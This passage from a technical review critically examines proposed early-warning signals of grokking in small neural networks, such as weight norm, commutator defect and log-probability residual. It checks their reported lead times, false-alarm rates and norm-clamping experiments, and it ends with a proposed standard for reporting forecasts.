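| One large push along the direction of the defect | not within the budget | about 1,500 |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | about 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Removing the gradient outside the main directions | about 28,500 | about 4,500 |
| Penalising the gradient outside those directions | not within the budget | delayed |

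The preprint describes the SCAN run with added noise as about 32% faster than the fastest ordinary run, but it grokked at step 8,500, only 11% sooner than step 9,500. In the preprint's own sweep, three ordinary runs at the same learning rate grokked even sooner, at steps 6,500 to 7,200. The slowed Dyck run is also within the ordinary range, since Dyck runs at that learning rate grokked between steps 2,900 and 7,500. The two clearest effects came from removing part of the gradient on SCAN and from the large push on Dyck, which halved the grokking time. The same kind of push stopped SCAN from grokking, so raising the defect has no consistent effect.

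### What the alarm reveals about timing

The per-run tables in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* allow a direct test of whether an earlier alarm means earlier grokking. Each row below lists runs that differ only in their random seed, in the same order in both columns:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking time |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |
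| Dyck, 0.0005 | 600; 400; 1,000 | 5,800; 6,800; 10,800 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.003 | 500; 1,000 | 2,100; 1,200 |
| Dyck, 0.01 | 900; 300; 200 | 11,900; 2,900; 3,700 |
| SCAN, 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |

These rows contain 22 pairs of runs with the same task and learning rate. The run with the earlier alarm grokked first in nine pairs and second in eight, and the alarms came at the same step in the other five. The order of the alarms therefore predicted the order of grokking about as well as guessing would. On Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 in all three runs, though one took more than twice as long as another to grok. At 0.0001, runs with earlier alarms grokked later.

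The long leads on Dyck also depend on a strict definition of grokking. Another analysis in the same preprint dates grokking to the first step with 95% test accuracy. By that definition, the same seeds at a learning rate of 0.001 grok at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000. The third run's lead then falls from 7,300 steps to 800, so most of its reported warning came after the network had reached 95% test accuracy.

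The preprint nevertheless claims that generalisation follows the alarm within a predictable window. On SCAN, the fitted rule is

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

and it explains 99% of the variation in the logarithm of lead time. The fit for Dyck has an exponent of 1.13, and the one for modular arithmetic 1.27. Because the exponents are above 1, Xu argues that the warning becomes proportionally longer in slower runs, where it is most valuable.

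An observer can't use this rule directly to predict the grokking time, because the rule requires that time as an input. Lead time is grokking time minus the time of the alarm, so grokking time appears on both sides. On SCAN, the alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. In the slow runs, the lead time is therefore nearly equal to the grokking time, which almost guarantees a close fit. If every alarm in those 11 runs had come at step 1,000, regardless of what the network was doing, the same calculation would give practically the same law, with an exponent of 1.21 and 98.5% of the variation explained.

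The rule also breaks down for long runs. Setting lead time equal to grokking time gives 0.149 × t^0.18 = 1, so t is about 39,000. Beyond that step, the predicted lead is longer than the time to grokking, which would place the alarm before training began. One of the 11 fitted runs grokked at step 115,000, where the rule gives a lead of about 140,000 steps. The Dyck rule fails in the same way beyond about step 51,000.

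Solving the SCAN rule backwards from an alarm at step 1,500 gives two possible grokking steps, about 4,700 and 29,000. The two SCAN runs with an alarm at that step grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. The rule has no solution for alarms after about step 2,400.

### Runs that never generalise

Xu examines two modular arithmetic operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, that never grokked, even with weight decay. In those runs the defect grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline, well above the factor of ten that the alarm requires. The alarm also requires the defect to pass a fixed level of 20, and Xu doesn't report how many of these runs would have set it off.

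Xu reports that networks trained without weight decay did not generalise, although their defect growth was comparable to that in the successful runs. Xu again does not count alarms. The later preprint claims zero false positives in six runs without weight decay on SCAN and Dyck, but this means only that none of the six networks grokked, and alarms may still have gone off. Wang and colleagues did count alarms in negative runs for their log-probability signal.

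In Xu's two-task experiments, direct measurements of curvature also failed to distinguish the networks that grokked from those that didn't. Xu calculated the most negative curvature of the loss in any direction. It averaged about −63 with a weight decay of 1.0, −36 at 0.5 and −17 at 0.1, and all of those networks grokked. Without weight decay none did, but the average was about −50, between the values for decays of 0.5 and 1.0.

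Another measurement in the first preprint separates the two groups better. It compares the strength of the second and third main directions among the last ten weight updates. The gap between the two fell before grokking in all 12 successful runs, typically about fortyfold. In 12 runs on the same operations without weight decay, it fell in only one, and that network grokked unexpectedly at step 41,700. The result is promising, but the two groups differed in weight decay, which an observer would already know. The gap is also a difference of squares, so it would fall fortyfold if every update became about six times smaller.

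Xu could reply that an early sign of the right conditions for grokking is useful even if it doesn't predict when grokking will happen, because someone with dozens of slow runs has to decide which to continue. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm came at step 3,000 of 115,000. If runs without an alarm by step 5,000 never grokked, stopping them then would save most of the computing time. Computing the defect requires only training data. The first preprint makes a similarly modest claim, that a rising defect shows that the shape of the loss around the weights is changing but doesn't show whether the network will grok.

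This use would still depend on distinguishing runs that succeed from runs that fail. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the defect also rises in runs that never generalise, and some networks grok without a detectable alarm. A higher threshold might help. On modular arithmetic with weight decay, the defect eventually grew at least 513-fold in every run that grokked and at most 47-fold in those that didn't, so an alarm at 100 times the baseline would have separated them. But that alarm would have come later, since Xu found that the two groups overlap early in training, and it might still go off in networks trained without decay.

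## Does the weight norm cause the jump or only accompany it?

A signal can predict an event without causing it, as long as the two remain correlated. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and in Varma and colleagues' account it also favours the general solution. The norm could therefore fall before the jump without causing it. In that case, a threshold learned from such runs would stop working if the regularisation, loss or architecture changed. The norm already has a mixed record as an alarm, since Golwala's norm alarm came after grokking on multiplication but long before grokking on permutations.

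If a network groks without any fall in its weight norm, the fall is not necessary for grokking, but a small norm might still make grokking happen sooner.

### A nearly constant norm at the jump

The best evidence for a norm threshold comes from Truong and colleagues, who recorded the norm at which freely trained networks reached 90% test accuracy. They trained two-layer feed-forward networks on modular addition, with 12 to 16 random starts per setting. At modulus 59 and a weight decay of 1, the norm at grokking was 56.4 when 30% of the addition table was used for training and 55.7 when 65% was used. Across five training fractions, the norm varied by 1–2%. With a weight decay of 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking time changed sevenfold.

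They call this value the critical norm. At modulus 59, it was about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3. Raising the accuracy threshold that defines grokking from 80% to 95% changed the critical norm by less than 2%. Other measurements are less consistent. In one that Truong and colleagues cite, Manir and Rupa found that the norm at grokking varied by 14.5% across five networks.

If the jump happened when the weight norm reached a threshold, the norm at the jump would be nearly the same in every run, but an equilibrium would also produce this regularity. Weight decay and the loss gradient eventually balance, so networks with the same decay settle near the same norm. If something else triggers the jump late in that process, the norm will already be close to that value.

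Close to equilibrium, small errors in the norm also cause larger errors in the predicted time. In the earlier example, the norm fell from 80 towards a floor of 45. It would reach 50.5 after about 1,850 steps and 49.5 after about 2,050, so a 1% error in a threshold of 50 shifts the forecast by about 5%.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Grokking does not require a falling weight norm, because a network can grok while its norm is rising. Golechha (2024) showed this on MNIST in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, using a three-layer network with 1,000 training images, starting weights eight times the usual size and a weight decay of 0.01. In the ordinary run, the norm fell as the network generalised. Golechha then subtracted 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm from the loss, which rewards large weights. The norm kept rising, and the network still grokked.

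Such a small term can matter because AdamW scales up tiny gradients. If the gradient of the original loss has vanished and AdamW's ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the extra term enlarges each weight by about 0.004% per step, four times as fast as weight decay shrinks it.

Golechha's evidence for grokking with a rising norm comes from one MNIST set-up, which Golechha found by adjusting the extra term by hand. Weight decay was on in that experiment, and the norm fell on the film reviews. Truong and colleagues incorrectly describe this work as showing grokking with a rising norm on both datasets, even without weight decay.

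Golechha also proposed three measures to replace the norm. The first is the share of a layer's units that are nearly inactive, which levelled off just before the network began to generalise. The second is how much the outputs change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. The third is an entropy of the absolute weights, which fell sharply at generalisation whether the norm was rising or falling. But Golechha computed this entropy from the raw weights rather than from each weight's share of the total, so it still depends on the norm and changes if every weight is doubled. None of the three measures has an alarm threshold or a reported lead time.

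Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other kinds of regularisation. One penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. Another penalises the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices that use few independent directions. Both produced grokking in a feed-forward network trained on addition modulo 97. With the penalty on absolute values, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose after memorisation, and the network still generalised.

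A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer always equals the second input, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2. Weights of 0.4 and 0.8 fit this example (0.4 + 1.6 = 2), as do weights of 0 and 1. The first pair has the smaller norm (0.89 against 1), but for inputs of 1 and 1 it gives 1.2 instead of 1. The second pair has the smaller sum of absolute weights (1 against 1.2). Penalising that sum therefore moves the model towards the right rule while the norm rises, whereas weight decay moves it towards the wrong rule.

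On problems with this kind of sparse solution, Notsawo and co-authors report that weight decay alone causes an abrupt change in test error without leading to generalisation. A falling norm could easily trigger a false alarm in such a run.

They also prove that, if the training loss is well behaved near the starting weights, the wait is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) for any penalty that favours the general solution. Weight decay is only one such penalty, so the inverse relation between decay and delay that Liu and colleagues found is not evidence that the norm in particular matters.

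### Rounding errors and lazy training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, obtained grokking without regularisation. They asked why networks without weight decay so often fail to generalise, and traced the failure to rounding errors.

A network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Once the network gets every training example right, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient then points largely in that direction, so the scores keep growing.

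In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. If the right answer's score is 25 higher than every other, each wrong answer contributes only e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹, as much to the softmax sum as the right one. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for that answer's score are both exactly 0, a condition called softmax collapse.

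With a moderately large training set, networks without weight decay began to generalise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. 64-bit arithmetic postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. When the exponential in the softmax was replaced with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, feed-forward networks grokked on three common tasks without regularisation, while their norms rose substantially. In another experiment, removing the part of the gradient that only scales the scores eliminated the delay.

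These changes show that grokking doesn't always require a falling norm. However, they alter the loss or the optimiser, so the norm may still affect grokking in ordinary runs. They also complicate forecasting, because whether a network generalises can depend on the precision of the arithmetic.

An older explanation attributes the delay to a change in how the network learns. Prieto and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), among others, who argue that shallow networks trained on squared error can grok without regularisation. On this view, the network first memorises the data through "lazy" training, recombining its initial internal features while barely changing them. It generalises later, through "rich" training, when it learns better features.

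Large starting weights tend to favour lazy training, so they could lengthen the delay even if the later shrinking of the weights had no effect of its own. Prieto and colleagues point out that this account leaves unclear why deeper networks, or networks trained with cross-entropy loss, often need weight decay before they start learning features.

### Matching the norm at the start

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether a small norm is enough to make a network generalise quickly. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, removed its smallest weights and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. When they trained this sparse network again, it generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

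A sparse network generalised much sooner than a full network whose starting weights had been scaled down to the same norm. Networks made equally sparse by other methods were no faster than the original. The first sparse network's speed must therefore have come from which weights remained, and that choice carried information from the finished solution.

However, Minegishi and colleagues matched the norm only at the start. The norm then fell to similar final values in all the networks, so the comparison doesn't show that a network can grok without a fall in the norm.

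They also took a network that had memorised its training set, froze its weights, and trained only the choice of which weights to remove. Test accuracy averaged 92% after 2,000 epochs, so a memorising network already contains a part that generalises fairly well. But removing weights also lowers the norm, so this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations either.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues controlled the norm for much longer. Starting after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights together after every step to clamp the total norm at a chosen multiple of its critical value. Training could still change the pattern of the weights and the balance between layers. Each clamped run had the same starting weights and training set as an unclamped one.

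Liu and colleagues had used a similar constraint to map the loss. In the online comments on *Paper summary: Omnigrok*, which discusses their work, a reader pointed out that one of their plots showed grokking at a constant norm, which a falling norm can't explain. One of the paper's authors agreed that fixing the norm sounded too simple to work on every task.

The clamp gave these median grokking times for addition modulo 59, with 16 random starts in each cell:

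| Held norm (multiple of critical norm) | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so they do not have to pass through the critical norm to grok. At a much smaller modulus, 31, networks held at 0.85 did not grok within the budget, which suggests that a norm can also be too small.

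Between 0.85 and 1.15, the times fit an exponential:

grokking time ∝ e^(7.5 × multiple)

This implies a 9.5-fold increase over that range, and the measured increase was 9.0-fold. The preprint's headline figure of 19-fold is the ratio of the measured medians at 1.30 and 0.85, a wider range, with a learning rate of 0.001 (27,925 to 1,492). The exponential would give about 29-fold over that range, but the growth slowed near the top. Some runs at 1.30 had not grokked when training stopped at step 30,000, so the true ratio is probably a little above 19.

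*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, casts doubt on the exponential at the upper end of its range. Truong repeated two of the clamped settings in 64-bit arithmetic. At a multiple of 1.15, the results barely changed. At 1.25, the 32-bit networks grokked at around step 25,400, close to the exponential's prediction of about 26,000, with softmax collapse on 31% of the training examples. The 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000.

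Rounding errors may therefore cause the slower growth at high norms. Softmax collapse seems to have made grokking happen earlier here, whereas it stopped generalisation in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues. The 64-bit result also weakens the claim that a high norm only delays grokking, because nobody knows whether those networks would have grokked later.

The exponent is not constant across tasks either. Truong and colleagues fit a shared value of 7.5 to moduli from 41 to 71, although the estimates for individual moduli fall steadily from 7.9 to 7.1 as the modulus grows. In the follow-up, the slope at modulus 97 works out at about 6.2 in the same units. Someone who measured the exponent at a small modulus would therefore overestimate how much a high norm slows a network at a larger one.

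### Ruling out other explanations for the clamp's effect

Rescaling the weights after every step might itself disturb training. To check this, Truong copied networks at step 800 and trained the copies in different ways. At modulus 59, copies held at their step-800 norm took another 7,200 steps to grok, and copies held 15% above it took 24,162. Both groups were rescaled at every step, so the difference must come from the norm. Copies trained without rescaling took 4,225 steps, as their norms fell.

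A falling norm therefore speeds up grokking in these networks. But the copies held above their starting norm also grokked eventually, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that a delay requires the norm to fall.

The clamp also tests an explanation by Lyle and colleagues, which Truong and colleagues discuss. It attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. On this view, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times the critical value should slow grokking about as much as cutting the learning rate by a quarter. But this increase in the norm slowed grokking ninefold at a learning rate of 0.001, while cutting the learning rate to an eighth slowed it only 1.7 to 3.2 times. The effective learning rate can therefore explain only a small part of the norm's effect here.

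Stronger weight decay is harder to rule out. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that holding the norm below its critical value speeds up grokking no more than stronger decay would. They claim that the slow, high-norm states differ because no weight decay can reach them. But they compared the clamp only with decays of 1 and above. In their measurements, unclamped networks with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as under the clamp at 1.15.

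When training continued after a single rescaling of the weights to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the critical norm, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting with small weights didn't speed up grokking, because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

This seems to conflict with the claim, repeated in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that controlling the starting norm can induce or eliminate grokking. The strength of the weight decay may explain the difference. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, most of a change in the norm disappears within a few thousand steps. With the weight decay of 0.01 in Golechha's MNIST experiment, that takes a few hundred thousand steps, so the starting weights can influence the whole run.

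### From large weights to slow learning

Scaling up the weights also scales up the network's scores, so the clamp alone can't show whether the larger norm or the larger scores slow grokking. Truong separated the two by dividing the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before computing the loss, which shrinks the scores without changing the norm.

At modulus 59, holding the norm 15% above its critical value lengthened the delay from 3,500 to 12,425 steps. With the norm still held there, a temperature of 1.5 cut the delay to 4,525 steps, and 1.7 cut it to 3,250. The time to memorise hardly changed. Truong estimates that restoring the scores to their original size removes 83% of the increase in grokking time at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97.

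The likely explanation is that large weights make the network very confident about its training examples, so the loss gradient becomes small and leaves little to drive further learning. In the extreme case, called softmax collapse, part of the gradient disappears completely.

The size of the scores might therefore be a better signal than the norm. Over 12 combinations of norm and temperature at each modulus, it explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time. But Truong measured the scores at the jump, which is too late to predict its timing. A forecast would need measurements from earlier in the run.

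The relation also fails in a transformer without layer normalisation. Raising the norm by 15% slowed grokking 13-fold, and a higher temperature again shortened the delay. But the scores at grokking were smaller in the slowed networks than in the ordinary ones, the reverse of the pattern in feed-forward networks. Truong attributes this to erratic growth in the transformer's scores but does not estimate how much of the effect the scores explain.

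The loss function matters too. Mean squared error penalises the gap between each score and a target value, so the targets largely fix the size of the scores. Under this loss, changing the temperature barely altered the scores, yet raising the norm still slowed grokking, through a mechanism that Truong doesn't identify. It is unclear which loss Golechha's MNIST experiment used, because the text describes the log-probability loss but the list of settings gives mean squared error.

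### Where the norm sets the pace

The same increase in the norm has very different effects in different networks:

| Network | Loss | Grokking time at 1.15 times the critical norm, relative to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | log-probability | 3.3 to 3.4 times as long |
| Feed-forward | mean squared error | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Transformer without layer normalisation | log-probability | 11 to 13 times |

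Layer normalisation largely removes this control. If every weight before a normalisation step doubles, the step scales the result back down, so the size of those weights has little effect on the answers. In transformers with layer normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions. The norm of the output layer, which comes after the last normalisation and sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3–5%, so it would be a better basis for a threshold. But holding that norm above its usual value delayed grokking at most about twofold, and doing the same to earlier layers had a similar effect.

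Even without layer normalisation, the weight norm at grokking isn't as close to constant on other tasks as it is on modular addition. On sparse parity, it still hardly changed with the learning rate, but it drifted with the amount of training data.

The evidence supports the claim that a higher weight norm makes grokking take longer in small networks without layer normalisation. Under the log-probability loss, much of that effect seems to come from larger scores. The evidence does not support a universal norm at which networks generalise, and some networks generalise while their norm rises. All the results from clamping the norm come from two preprints with the same first author, on small networks and mostly on modular addition.

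## Do the signals work as forecasts once false alarms are counted?

A signal can forecast grokking only if it behaves differently in runs that grok and runs that don't. Most reported lead times come only from runs that grokked, so they can't show such a difference.

### The sceptical case

Researchers found most of these signals by looking back at runs that grokked, and a signal found this way can easily pass a statistical test. Xu reports that the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters, raised an alarm before grokking in all 12 modular-arithmetic runs, and puts the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 4,000. That calculation assumes that an uninformative alarm is as likely to come after grokking as before it. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would be uninformative and would still have come before grokking in all 12 runs.

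A very early alarm can also tell us very little about when grokking will happen. With a much lower learning rate and weaker weight decay, Xu's networks grokked at around step 570,000. The alarm reportedly came about 558,000 steps earlier, which puts it at around step 12,000, with 98% of the wait still to go.

Small samples can also make a signal look predictive when it isn't. Besides the distance ratio, Golwala tested an alarm based on a running average of the gradient. In three of eight runs, it went off about 2,000 steps before grokking. Someone who had trained only those three networks could have concluded that the alarm predicts grokking. But in all three it went off at step 3,100, the first measurement at which the rule allowed an alarm, and in the other five runs it went off 300 to 6,500 steps after grokking.

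Golwala rejects that alarm as unreliable, but also claims that the distance ratio's lead tends to increase with the modulus. The evidence is one run at each of four moduli, and it doesn't show an increasing trend. The lead was 1,800 steps at modulus 43, 2,600 at 67, 500 at 97 and 800 at 113.

The most serious gaps are the lack of negative runs and of simple comparisons:

| Source | Origin of the alarm threshold | Negative runs with a known alarm result | Comparison with a constant guess |
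|---|---|---|---|
| Notsawo and colleagues | no threshold | none | none |
| *Spectral Entropy Collapse* | the tested runs themselves | three at most | none |
| Golwala | one separate run | none | none |
| Xu | fixed multiple of an early baseline | none | none |
| Wang and colleagues | rule of thumb | 12 in the main test | none |
| Howe, grokking runs | separate training runs | yes, number not stated | none |

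The missing comparison with test loss matters partly because Golwala's ratio is slow to compute. It took 82 milliseconds on 1,000 held-out examples, about 25 times as long as a training step. Test loss needs only the network's outputs on the same examples, so the ratio would have to give clearly better warning to justify the extra computation.

### Choosing the event

How far an alarm precedes grokking can depend on how the researcher defines grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* counts a network learning Dyck, the bracket-depth task, as having grokked once it reaches 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row. One network with a learning rate of 0.01 first crossed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but didn't hold it for three evaluations until step 11,900. The alarm's lead is therefore 11,000 steps by the preprint's definition, and zero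 if the first crossing counts as grokking.

That run is extreme, because test accuracy at this learning rate crossed the 98% line more than 80 times. But the looser 95% definition shortened the leads in steadier Dyck runs too, and in three SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0001 it cuts the average lead from 5,767 steps to 2,033.

Either definition can be reasonable. Someone deciding when to stop training needs to know when accuracy will stay high, while someone watching for a new ability needs to know when it first appears. The danger is that a researcher chooses the definition after seeing which one gives the longer lead. Howe adds a rule against defining the event as a fraction of a run's own highest score, which failed twice in Howe's work because a single outlier late in training can change the event's measured time.

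Counting false alarms also requires a definition of failure. Howe distinguishes three kinds of negative run: networks that would grok if training continued, networks that have learned the wrong structure, and networks that can't learn the task because the experimenter has made it impossible. In the first kind, an alarm may be right but early. This matters for Wang and colleagues' results, because they stopped training at step 6,000, and some of their networks without weight decay needed more than 500,000 steps to generalise.

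### The log-probability residual

Wang and colleagues look for moments when a network's confidence in its training answers stops changing in a regular way. They trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 and defined grokking as 99% test accuracy. Their signal, the log-probability residual, takes five steps:

1. Every two training steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, for the same 100 training examples.
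2. Summarise the 100 values with 19 quantiles: the value that 5% of them fall below, the value that 10% fall below, and so on up to 95%.
3. In each 500-step window, fit a linear rule that predicts the next set of quantiles from the most recent ones.
4. Starting from the beginning of the window, use the rule to reconstruct the rest. The residual is the size of the error divided by the size of the recorded values.
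5. Raise the alarm if the residual is more than ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row.

For example, suppose a single quantity takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73. Multiplying by 0.9 at each step reproduces the series, so the residual is zero. If the quantity instead recovers after the third value, giving 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9, 1, no single multiplier fits both the fall and the recovery. The best one, 0.994, gives an almost flat line and a residual of 0.11.

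The method needs no test data and no knowledge of the solution. But it can't raise an alarm until the second of the two windows has ended, and these networks typically grok at around step 3,400.

The main test used 17 networks with new random seeds:

| | Alarm before grokking, or at any time in a negative run | No such alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked | 4 | 1 |
| Did not grok by step 6,000 | 6 | 6 |

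The alarm went off in four of the five runs that grokked, a detection rate of 0.80, and in six of the 12 that did not, a false-alarm rate of 0.50. So 40% of the runs with an alarm grokked, compared with 29% of all 17 runs. This improvement could easily be luck. If alarms went off in ten of the 17 runs at random, they would include at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time.

The alarm would be right less often where grokking is rarer. If only one run in ten grokked, and the alarm still went off in 80% of the runs that grok and 50% of those that don't, then out of 100 runs it would go off in eight that grok and 45 that don't. About 15% of its alarms would be correct.

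The four timely alarms came a median of 1,068 steps before grokking, with a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426. The individual leads, recovered from the reported figures, were about 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came 226 steps too late. A forecast of grokking 1,068 steps after the alarm would typically have been off by about 890 steps in the four detected runs. Networks with a weight decay of 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361, so guessing that average every time would have been more than twice as accurate.

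On a second set of seeds, with five grokking runs and 11 negative runs, the same rule raised no alarms. Across both sets, it detected four of ten grokking runs and gave false alarms in six of 23 negative runs.

### A high score for ranking runs

Wang and colleagues' most impressive result is an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen negative run. The study had 5 × 12 = 60 such pairs, and the score ranked 56 of them correctly. The 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

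The preprint's AUROC of 0.93 is hard to reconcile with its alarm counts. A looser rule, requiring only one window at five times the baseline, caught all five grokking runs but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 negative runs. A stricter rule, at 20 times the baseline, caught two grokking runs and gave three false alarms. The preprint treats these rules as different thresholds for one detector, but a curve through the three pairs of detection and false-alarm rates can't have an area above 0.80. The AUROC must therefore be based on a different way of scoring the runs, perhaps one that ignores whether an alarm came in time.

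The test also mixes runs with different weight decays. Wang and colleagues used five values from 0 to 2 and left out the runs at 2, which generalised early. The run counts imply that all five grokking networks had a decay of 1 and all 12 negative ones had 0.5 or less, so weight decay alone would have separated the two groups before training began.

This may explain why the weight norm does so well in another of their comparisons, since weight decay strongly affects the norm. Over 22 runs, the norm had an AUROC of 0.98, while each run's highest residual scored 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. Networks without weight decay had the highest residuals on average.

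Yet a signal can rank finished runs almost perfectly without showing, during a run, that the jump is near. Wang and colleagues set each signal's threshold to produce false alarms in half the negative runs from one set of seeds, then tested it on other seeds. The norm missed all four grokking runs, while the residual detected three, with a median lead of 274 steps.

### When the training recipe changes

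Howe tested whether an alarm tuned on ordinary runs still works when the training recipe changes. The benchmark has 466 runs, some with transformers on modular arithmetic and others with feed-forward networks on MNIST handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe held the weight norm at a chosen value or added a training term that shaped the network's representations. These interventions changed the grokking time by up to about a hundredfold, and the usual relationship between weight norm and grokking no longer held.

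Under the scoring rules, a forecaster can use only the measurements made so far and can raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the jump gets no lead time. Howe chose thresholds on separate runs and allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Each part of the data had to contain at least five negative runs, a rule Howe added after fitting a useless threshold to a single negative run.

On familiar MNIST recipes, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. It raised no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then registered predictions about new runs before training them, including runs with the norm held at a value the forecaster had not seen. The median lead on the new runs was 18,000 steps, and the pass mark was 5,200. This is better evidence for a usable grokking forecast than any earlier study provides.

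The combined forecaster failed when Howe tuned it only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions. An alarm based on the norm alone also failed, with a median lead of zero. The interventions had held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalise.

Suppose an alarm goes off only when the representations look well organised and the norm has fallen below 50. In ordinary runs, the norm condition prevents false alarms in networks that are organised but still far from grokking. But if someone holds the norm at 60 and the network groks anyway, the same condition stops the alarm from ever going off.

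A probe of the representations alone still worked after the change, with median leads between 4,400 and 16,400 steps. But this probe is prone to false alarms when some negative runs resemble successful ones. Howe partly solved this by combining the probe with a range of norms in which generalisation is possible. The combination kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no grokking run.

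Howe sensibly took the limits of the window from earlier papers on the mechanism rather than fitting them to the benchmark. But the benchmark's interventions come from the same line of papers, so the window may not be independent of the runs that tested it. Using the window also requires already knowing the role of the norm.

Thresholds fitted on MNIST failed on modular arithmetic, and vice versa. Xu's measurements suggest one reason why fixed thresholds transfer poorly. The commutator defect peaked at around 10,000 at the lowest learning rate but only 20 to 60 at the highest, so it easily passes the alarm's fixed minimum of 20 at the lowest rate but may barely reach it at the highest.

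Howe also tested a label-free probe, which measures the representations without using the right answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a preregistered confirmation test on new networks, it gave false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. Within individual runs, it mostly detected the intervention.

If networks with an extra training term grok early, any measurement that responds to that term will seem to predict early grokking, even if it holds no information about which of two networks with the same recipe will grok first. Wang and colleagues' mixture of weight decays creates a similar problem.

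### Bad alarms or bad signals

A defender of these signals could argue that the failures come from particular alarm rules. A badly placed threshold can make an informative signal look useless, and a better threshold or a second measurement might fix this. Howe's combination of a probe and a norm window is an example.

The reply is somewhat convincing for the log-probability residual. Seventeen runs are too few to find a good threshold or rule one out, and there is separate evidence that a high residual is informative. When Wang and colleagues made small random changes to the weights, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps changed about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. The pattern reversed when they sorted the same runs by weight norm, so the residual isn't merely a proxy for the norm.

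Wang and colleagues also claim less than the phrase "early warning" suggests. They describe the residual as a way to find the part of training where the transition happens, and explicitly say it is not a universal predictor. Halving the learning rate when the alarm went off did not reliably speed up grokking, and one network in ten then failed to grok.

The reply is weaker for Xu's defect, because a higher threshold would separate the modular-arithmetic runs with weight decay only late in training. Xu acknowledges that the separation is "only apparent retrospectively".

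In Howe's modular-arithmetic runs, no threshold catches the networks that grok without also catching some that fail, because some failed networks score at least as high as successful ones do before grokking. If, for example, successful networks reach 0.6 before they grok and some failed ones reach 0.7, any alarm set low enough to catch the successes also goes off for those failures. Such a signal needs a second measurement that can tell a nearly finished solution from a stuck one. Howe didn't find one for these runs, though this was one author's search over a limited set of signals.

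The reply therefore supports the possibility of a good forecast, but not the existing forecasts. Anyone who uses an alarm must fix its threshold before knowing how the run will end, so choosing the threshold is part of the method. The MNIST result shows that a threshold fixed in advance can work on a familiar training recipe, and Howe reports further success with one ability in small language models.

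### What a credible test should report

Howe proposes a minimum standard for claims of early warning, which includes most of the requirements below. The comparisons with simple guesses come from the weaknesses of the other studies. A credible test would report:

1. The definition of the event and the limit on training steps, both fixed before the test, and how the lead changes under another reasonable definition.
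2. The complete alarm rule, fixed on runs that play no part in the test.
3. The number of alarms in grokking runs and in negative runs, including alarms that came too late. Some of the negative runs should have the same settings as the successful ones, and some should have built part of the right structure.
4. The lead in every run, and whether earlier alarms mean earlier grokking among runs with the same settings.
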